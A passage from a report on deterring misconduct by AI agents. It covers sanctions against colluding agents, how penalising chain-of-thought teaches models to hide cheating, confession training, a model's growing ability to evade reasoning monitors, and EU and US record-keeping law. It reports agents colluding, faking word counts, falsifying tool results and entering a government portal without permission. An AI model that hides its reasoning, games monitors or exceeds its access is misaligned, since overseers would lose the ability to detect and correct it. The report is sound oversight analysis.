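But announcing penalties did not make most firms comply from the start. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recorded at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first took effect around the fifth round on average. In all, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. The agents seem to have changed their behaviour mostly after a warning or a fine. That would be too late for a breach that can do serious harm the first time, such as publishing stolen credentials.

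The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Unlike the firms with written rules, the sanctioned firms received regular updates on their status and specific advice to diversify their production. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the notices. The program monitored much the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so an agent that learned to stay within the program's thresholds would get a better score almost automatically. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game these fixed thresholds.

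Specialisation also doesn't prove that agents intend to collude. An agent might settle on one product because it stopped experimenting too early. Sanctions that pushed it to diversify would then appear to have reduced collusion, even if there had been none.

The result is hardest to apply to concealment because these agents could not hide their output. The sanctions program read it directly from the market, and no agent could falsify it or move it elsewhere. Penalties for agents that can do those things would have to be much larger, as the deterrence model shows, or would have no effect. The researchers did not compare sanctions with and without the log, so the experiment does not measure the effect of logging. It supports the narrower conclusion that sanctions can work on conduct that an operator measures independently of the agents, such as payments confirmed by a bank.

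Two firms without a private channel are also a much simpler case than several hundred agents exchanging messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to test larger markets and explicit communication. They also suggest training models on the sanctions, so that a model would learn from the fines rather than read about them. That could produce more lasting improvement, but it would change what the model learns about being caught.

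### Penalties in training

Training strengthens whatever scored well, so a penalty that depends on a reviewer's verdict does nothing to discourage misconduct that the reviewer misses.

Suppose a model attempts an unsolvable task 100 times. An honest attempt scores zero and cheating scores 10. A monitor reads the chain of thought and subtracts 50 points whenever the model writes about cheating, but it always misses cheating that the model does not write about. The average score over the 100 attempts is −15.

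| What the model does | Runs | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 40 | −40 | −25 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 10 | +25 |
| Works honestly | 50 | 0 | +15 |

A common training method makes each behaviour more or less likely depending on how far it scores above or below the average. Here it would encourage honest work, but it would encourage unwritten cheating more. Once the model had stopped writing about cheating, unwritten cheating would still score 10 points more than honest work, so training would keep strengthening it. Meanwhile, the monitor's alerts would fall from 40 per 100 runs towards zero.

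A penalty aimed specifically at concealment has the same weakness, because undetected attempts to hide keep their full reward.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning as one of the clearest risks to monitoring. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may learn to omit incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI reports that it demonstrated this in earlier research, and its policy is not to grade the reasoning of models in training.

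Under this policy, a monitor can read the reasoning and alert people, but its findings do not affect the model's score, so the developer keeps a measurement that training has not directly taught the model to defeat. The drawback is that a developer who finds misconduct this way cannot use the finding to penalise the model and has to fix the cause by other means, for example by closing the loophole that rewarded cheating.

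#### What happened when companies graded reasoning by accident

OpenAI later discovered that it had broken its own policy because some of its graders, the AI models that score transcripts during training, had seen the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the company's Instant and mini models. Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This was the third such incident at the company.

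These mistakes were an unplanned test of weaker pressure on reasoning. OpenAI found no clear drop in how well monitors could detect misconduct in the affected models, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings on accidentally grading models' reasoning during training with Redwood Research, whose reviewer mostly agreed with them. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judges that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have raised. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misconduct from what a model writes) stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

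This evidence rules out a large effect, but a rare one could go undetected. The reviewer imagines that a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the graded runs, and that the grader lowers the score only in those runs. The model might then learn to omit such thoughts without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the standard measure would not change. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so this would involve 15 runs in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Training involves so many runs that even a tiny fraction of them could matter.

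The reviewer estimates a chance of around 3 per cent that the models learned to suppress such thoughts. If they did, their reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but the developer would lose earlier evidence that the models had dangerous goals.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had received, and the experiments did not substantially change the features OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer finds this compelling for those features but notes that others may change faster. Some of OpenAI's reassurances also rest on unpublished evidence. The reviewer concludes that the published evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected the company of selecting what to report.

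The accidents therefore do not contradict OpenAI's earlier finding. Direct pressure on reasoning can make a model hide misconduct, but a small amount does not seem to have caused much concealment. Redwood Research's reviewer thinks it is very hard to work out how much pressure is safe, partly because the amount of training OpenAI uses is commercially sensitive.

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when graders never see that reasoning. Researchers have seen training on a model's outputs affect its reasoning too. Developers may also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits that make reasoning less informative. The reviewer thinks either effect could easily matter more than the accidental grading did.

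The spillover is a particular problem for penalties on concealment. A developer who penalises false final reports is grading only the output, not the chain of thought, but the model might still learn to think about its misconduct in more acceptable terms. A cautious developer could base such penalties on records outside the model's control and keep at least one monitor out of training. If that monitor's alerts fell much faster than the misconduct found in the records, the model would probably be getting better at hiding.

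### Rewarding confession

Developers can also reward a model for disclosing what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model completes a task and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The developer scores the report only for honesty, and what the model admits there doesn't lower its score for the task. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives a further reward for admitting it.

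OpenAI researchers tried the method on GPT-5. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they trained the model normally on various tasks, but a quarter of the time they had it report on its compliance instead of training it on the task.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that had to meet word-count requirements. The model did not count the words, but added a number in brackets to each sentence to give the impression that it had. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirements. The article notes that OpenAI presents confession as a way to expose problems, not prevent them. Since the model keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving, confession alone gives it no reason to behave better.

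#### How often models confess

OpenAI's headline figure is a false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess. Runs in which the model behaved well also lower the rate, so it does not mean that the model admitted 95.6 per cent of its violations.

Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* gives an average confession rate of 74.3 per cent, with a rate of at least half in 11 of the 12 sets of tests. If that is the share of violations the model admitted, the two figures fit together roughly like this:

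| In 1,000 test runs | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 171 |
| Violation confessed | 127 |
| Violation not confessed | 44 |

This suggests that the model left out about a quarter of its violations, but the figure is only an estimate because averages over different tests do not combine exactly. Results vary considerably between tests, and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports a rate of nearly 90 per cent for some tests of hacking.

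A model may fail to confess that it broke its instructions because it misunderstood them, not because it is lying. Rewarding honesty cannot make a model report a violation it has not detected.

An operator would also need to know how often agents confess falsely, which the 4.4 per cent figure does not cover. Suppose three of a firm's 3,000 daily runs contain a real violation and agents wrongly confess in 1 per cent of the others. Staff would receive about two true confessions a day and 30 false ones. They could check that many, but a confession would be weak grounds for a penalty unless other records supported it.

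#### Why confession might stay honest

A model might learn to fool the grader of its confessions, as it might any other grader. The researchers tested this by having a weaker model grade both the answers and the confessions. As training continued, the model got better at exploiting the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, according to The Decoder.

One plausible explanation is that honesty was the easier way to earn the confession reward. The model only had to describe what it had done, whereas a convincing lie would have taken more work and earned no extra reward. This depends on the two scores being separate. If a developer started lowering the task score whenever the model admitted a violation, training would begin to favour silence.

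An operator can also undermine the arrangement indirectly, by collecting confessions from working agents and using them to train the confessed behaviour out of the next model. That model may learn to confess less as well as to misbehave less. As with a monitor, the operator can use a confession to find and fix the cause of a problem without attaching a penalty to it.

Confession would also need to cover more in a multi-agent system. An agent that reports only on its own compliance might not mention a message board it had read but not used. The instructions could include questions about contact with other agents and any channels the agent had found.

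### When a model believes it is being watched

The agents in the market experiment were warned in written rules that someone might be monitoring their decisions, and collusion did not reliably fall. The warning was vague, though, and the agents saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

OpenAI's March 2026 study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* examined what models could do if they knew about a monitor. The researchers created over 13,000 tasks by taking existing test questions and adding an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. A model passed if its chain of thought followed the instruction. The researchers call the ability to do this controllability, and a model that has it might also be able to keep evidence of misconduct out of its reasoning.

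The 13 models' pass rates ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores slightly. The researchers also used an automated search for prompts that would give a model more control, but the improvements carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

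The study tested whether models could follow instructions such as writing in lowercase, not whether they would choose to hide something like a theft. A model may be better at one than the other. OpenAI accepts that an ideal test would use models that already pursued their own goals and had a reason to evade the monitor.

By September, the ability had grown. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, GPT-6 Astra can control its reasoning well enough to reduce detection if someone tells it about the monitor or instructs it to evade one. Announcing monitoring may therefore discourage some misconduct, but it also tells a capable agent that its reasoning is being read, which could help it evade detection. In July, expecting a transcript check also led some agents to falsify tool results.

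To isolate the effect of logging, a researcher would give identical agents the same tasks and permissions, with only one difference: a sentence telling some of them that someone reviews their logs. The researcher would count misconduct from a separate record that the agents did not know about. Comparing agents that believe they are in a test with agents that believe their situation is real would not isolate this effect. A model that thinks it is in a test may also think that nobody can be hurt, so any difference in its behaviour might have nothing to do with being watched. The March study at least separated monitoring from testing, by telling models in one condition that they were being monitored and in another that they were being evaluated.

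### Whether reasoning will stay readable

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI also warns that this advantage may be fragile, because changes in training methods, data or model size could remove it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that work, measures the advantage by multiplying a monitor's recall by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of misconduct and clears 90 per cent of innocent cases scores 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. The measure is useful for comparing models, but an operator also needs the false-positive rate by itself to estimate staff workload.

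The March study found that larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but that control fell as models reasoned for longer or went through more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but acknowledged that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

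Training may also increase a model's control over its reasoning. In a discussion of *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' post about their own study, one contributor hypothesises that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had unusually high control because its developer had put pressure on its reasoning. If so, penalising what a model writes could both remove particular thoughts and make the model better at controlling its reasoning in general.

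#### The change with GPT-6 Astra

About six months later, new figures undermined this optimism. The trade news site Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in GPT-6 Astra. These figures are probably comparable with the earlier ones, because OpenAI promised in March to publish this measure with its new models. If so, Astra's score is about four times the highest that the March study found.

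Astra's monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage from the model's safety documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI tested the model both with and without encouragement to evade the monitor. According to The Stack, Astra often writes less than its predecessors and leaves out or weakens the evidence that a monitor needs, and it produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often.

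The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra independently and reached similar conclusions. The model can solve significantly harder problems than earlier models without showing its reasoning, and the reasoning it does show is more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Planning without writing anything down therefore seems to handicap agents less than it used to.

The institute also found a problem for companies that buy access to the model. OpenAI gives these customers summaries of the model's reasoning, but in long simulated cyberattacks up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing, which left customers no record of that reasoning to log.

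OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade a monitor comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Its ability to hide has therefore grown, but there is no clear evidence that it is more inclined to do so. The decline on standard evaluations still matters even if Astra never tries to evade anyone, because a monitor cannot use evidence that the model does not write down.

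#### What caused the decline

Astra's design includes a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Forkast connects this design with less legible reasoning. According to The Stack, OpenAI is confident that the architecture did not cause the decline in legibility, and links it to Astra's ability to perform tasks without putting its reasoning into words. People outside the company cannot easily tell the two explanations apart.

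Some safety experts worry more about what other companies will do next. They warn in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) that OpenAI has set a precedent and that others may extend the technique until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the March study, has also called for shared limits, because a company that accepts less readable models may gain an advantage over one that does not.

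Tomek Korbak, another of the study's researchers, said in September that he was deeply worried by the trend and that monitoring of reasoning had no good substitute. OpenAI has said it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit, which the statement quoted by The Stack does not define, unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay on the company's site that it would withhold further scaling as needed, but that he believed broader interventions were necessary.

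An operator can look for the same decline in its own logs. Each time it changes models, it can check how often the reasoning is missing or nearly empty, and whether its monitor still catches planted cases of misconduct. If the monitor catches fewer, the operator can give the new model fewer permissions.

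## Legal duties to keep records and penalties for companies

A penalty that fails to deter an AI agent may still deter the company that runs it, because the company has money to lose and expects to stay in business. The company also decides what to log, how long to keep the logs and who can read them. If an agent hides a payment from the company, the company can investigate. But once it discovers the payment, it may have its own reasons to hide it from a customer or a regulator, and incomplete logs make fault harder to prove.

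The European Union has approached this problem mainly by requiring companies to keep logs. US states have concentrated on reports and audits.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some fall on the provider, which develops or commissions a system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A firm that builds and runs its own agents can be both.

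Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the log to cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. It specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The article does not mention hash chains, outside witnesses or any other way of showing that someone has altered a log.

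Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. A national authority can demand access to a provider's logs if it gives reasons.

The maximum fines depend on the breach. For large companies, the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual revenue:

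| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% |
| Failing in a provider's or deployer's duties, including keeping logs | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | €7.5 million or 1% |

The maximum fine for misleading an authority is therefore lower than the maximum for most of the breaches it might conceal. Suppose a company with revenue of €20 billion has committed a breach that carries a fine of up to €600 million. If it answers the authority's questions honestly, the authority has a 40 per cent chance of proving the breach. If it gives misleading answers, the chance falls to 5 per cent, but if the authority does prove the breach, it also fines the company €200 million for misleading it. At the maximum rates, the expected fine is €240 million if the company is honest and €40 million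 if it is not. The fine for misleading the authority would have to exceed €4.2 billion before honesty led to the lower expected fine.

When setting a fine, authorities can consider whether the company cooperated, whether it reported the breach itself and whether it acted intentionally. They could fine an honest company well below the maximum, but they cannot fine a dishonest one above it.

The rules on misleading information are stricter for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models most agents run on. The European Commission can fine these providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of revenue for giving misleading information, the same maximum as for breaking the other rules.

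The logging duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems starts on the same dates, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains.

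A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator could therefore introduce a group of recruitment agents in November 2027 and avoid the logging duty as long as it did not change the design significantly. This exemption seems hard to keep with agents, because operators often replace the models they run on, but the Act does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

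### Multi-agent systems outside the high-risk rules

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment, or it can serve a use listed in an annex to the EU AI Act. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of these uses.

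*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that whether agents are high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what they do, not how they are built. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The three agents that sent a printer's $900 to a stranger would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Paying invoices is not a listed high-risk use, and the European Commission gives billing controls as an example of a non-safety function. If the same agents ranked job applicants, their provider and deployer would have to keep logs.

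The Act would also not require the operators of most teams of coding agents to keep a log, though they may still have to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The July attack came from an internal test, mostly of an unreleased research model, so the high-risk logging duties would probably not have applied even if they had been in force.

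Under the draft guidelines, a company cannot escape the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission would treat agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Gowling WLG, another law firm, concludes that companies must assess such systems from end to end. Assessing the whole system helps detect misconduct that involves several agents. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026).

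#### Whether operators must keep messages between agents

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a log of relevant events. It does not mention messages between agents, but a message could be such an event. If one recruitment agent told another to reject everyone over 50, that message would help to identify a risk to applicants' rights, so there is a good argument that the system must be able to record it. The log would not need to include a message that was only about whether a file had finished loading.

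Even for the first message, it is unclear whether the log must contain the message's text or record only that one agent contacted another. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. The argument applies at least as well to agents that delegate to one another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) goes further and describes reconstructing who authorised an action as a legal obligation for high-risk systems.

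That reading fits the purpose of Article 12 better than it fits the wording. The article requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a company could argue that less detail is appropriate. A cautious operator of high-risk agents would keep the content of any message that could influence a decision. Article 12 does not require operators to keep any messages from agents that are not high-risk.

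### State laws in the United States

Laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models. A bank that only runs agents built on someone else's model has no duties under these laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
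| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois adopted its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models. These summaries matter for agents because a model can do harm before release, as happened in July.

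The law's main innovation is that, from 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because the state no longer relies only on documents that developers write about themselves. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the law also covers the auditor's access and the retention and publication of audit results.

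An auditor with a legal right of access is in a stronger position than the outside investigators in July, who worked on terms agreed with OpenAI. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and what the auditor can check depends largely on the developer's own commitments. If the developer's published safety framework commits it to monitoring every internal agent, the auditor can compare the number of runs with the number of reviewed transcripts, but there is much less to check if the framework contains little about agents.

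California's 2026 registry of AI auditors is a way to find out who is doing audits, but it does not oblige any developer to commission one.

California's frontier AI law has the provision closest to a rule about concealment by agents. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The agents that falsified tool results in July might meet the first condition, because OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty. Whether they met the second is debatable, but agents that lied about splitting an invoice clearly would not.

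California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York allows penalties for false statements and missing reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds that Illinois's core duties closely follow those of the other two states.

The laws require little record-keeping. California requires a developer that removes sensitive details from a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. None of the three states sets a minimum period for keeping agents' transcripts, so a developer could report an incident on time but have no detailed record of how it happened.

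The penalties are also small for the largest companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 0.015 per cent of revenue. The EU's limit of 3 per cent would be 200 times as much.

### Fines for off-channel messages in finance

The closest human precedent for penalising a missing record is in American finance, where securities brokers must keep messages about their business for at least three years. The duty depends on a message's subject, so it covers a text about a deal even if an employee sends it from a private phone.

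In December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million because employees, including senior managers, had discussed business through personal texts, WhatsApp and private email. A second regulator fined JPMorgan's businesses another $75 million. The securities business admitted that its missing records had delayed the SEC's access to evidence in other investigations and sometimes made the evidence impossible to recover. In September 2022, 16 more firms agreed to pay the SEC a combined $1.1 billion. By late 2024, the SEC had penalised more than 100 firms a total of over $2 billion.

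The SEC had to show only that employees had discussed business on channels the firm did not record, not that the missing messages concealed fraud. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator penalise an operator for an unrecorded channel without first proving what the agents had sent over it.

The SEC also rewarded firms that reported their own violations, including the three that paid less in August 2024. The following month, it settled with the investment bank Qatalyst Partners without a fine because the bank had reported its violations, cooperated and corrected the problem.

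It is much harder to say how far conduct changed, because nobody can count the messages that bankers still send on private phones. Firms tightened their policies, bought software to archive messages and hired compliance consultants. Morgan Stanley cut the pay of some employees who had broken the rules, which shows how a penalty on a company can reach the people whose behaviour caused it. A fall in the number of cases could mean better compliance, better hiding or less enforcement. Later fines do not prove that the early ones failed, since many were for messages sent before the campaign began.

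The fines were also small relative to the largest firms' profits. JPMorgan Chase made a profit of $48.3 billion in 2021, so its $200 million in fines equalled about a day and a half of profit.

Critics objected that the SEC was punishing firms for lapses that no large employer could completely prevent. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, used the Qatalyst case to call for a more practical approach that respected employees' privacy. The SEC announced another group of settlements in January 2025, then moved away from such cases under its next chairman, Paul Atkins. Companies have less reason to invest in keeping records if they expect enforcement to weaken when a regulator's leadership changes.

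The criticism partly applies to AI agents too. An operator cannot record a channel it does not know exists, and fining it for every improvised message board would punish careful and careless companies alike. A fairer rule would penalise an operator that failed to look for unrecorded channels, or that found one and let it continue, as OpenAI did in June. Operators have an advantage over banks because they control their agents' computers and networks, while a bank has limited power over its employees' own phones.

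### Destroyed records and delayed disclosure

Courts can also penalise a party whose records are missing. In US federal civil cases, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If it fails to, and the permanent loss of those records harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. These rules apply much less to records that a company never made, or that it routinely deleted before it had reason to expect a dispute.

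Keeping records also does not ensure that a company tells anyone outside it about an incident. On 18 June 2026, the OpenAI agent that was compiling data on medical spending gained access to Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it.

A six-month retention rule would have preserved the log throughout this period, but it would not have made the disclosure happen any sooner. California's incident rules would probably not have helped either, because they concentrate on physical harm and catastrophic risk. A useful rule would set a reporting deadline that runs from when a company discovers that its agent has entered someone else's system without permission. The first notice could be short and sent before the investigation is finished, since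 OpenAI may have needed time to work out what had happened.

Employees can sometimes disclose information that a company withholds. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Illinois law creates confidential channels for reporting concerns and protects employees who use them. This resembles offering leniency to the first conspirator who confesses, except that the employee may have done nothing wrong.

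### Objections to record-keeping duties

The cost of compliance is a weak objection to the state laws, because the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, so developers should be able to reuse much of the work. The objection is stronger in the EU, where even a small company that uses a high-risk system must keep the system's logs. Storage is cheap, but a small firm may struggle to work out which of its agents' actions count as relevant events. The Act reduces a small firm's risk by limiting fines to the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage, but the firm must still do this work.

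Privacy is a more serious concern, because companies that must keep logs must also keep any personal information in them. According to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, the six-month minimum gives companies a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep such data. It does not justify keeping every transcript indefinitely. A company could delete most logs after six months and keep only those connected with an alert or a complaint, but it would lose the evidence of any misconduct that nobody had noticed yet.

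Companies also worry about revealing commercial secrets, since transcripts can expose customers' plans, source code and model training methods. Secrecy is a good reason to keep such material from the public, but not from an auditor bound to confidentiality. The EU requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. California's rule on redacted documents is also sensible, because an investigator can later check whether a company removed secrets or merely embarrassing material.

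Liability gives companies a reason to record less, which is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose an agent's misconduct would cost its operator €10 million if someone proved it. With full logs, the chance of proof is 40 per cent, so the operator expects to lose €4 million. With thin logs, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to €0.5 million, a saving of €3.5 million.

The expected fine for inadequate logs has to exceed this €3.5 million saving. The fine itself must therefore exceed €35 million if inspectors would discover the gap in one case in ten, or €7 million if they would discover it in half of all cases. Inspectors should find missing logs more easily than hidden misconduct, because they can check for runs without transcripts. The EU's maximum fine of €15 million would be enough in this example if they found about one gap in four. However, a company can lawfully save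 the €3.5 million on systems that the logging duty doesn't cover.

The example leaves out some benefits of full records, which also help an operator correct faults and defend itself against false accusations. A legislature could increase these benefits by reducing penalties for operators whose logs are complete, or by limiting how regulators can use what they find, as the US aviation regulator did with cockpit voice recordings. Too much protection would leave victims without a remedy, so it is probably better to reduce fines for honest record-keepers but leave compensation for harm unchanged.
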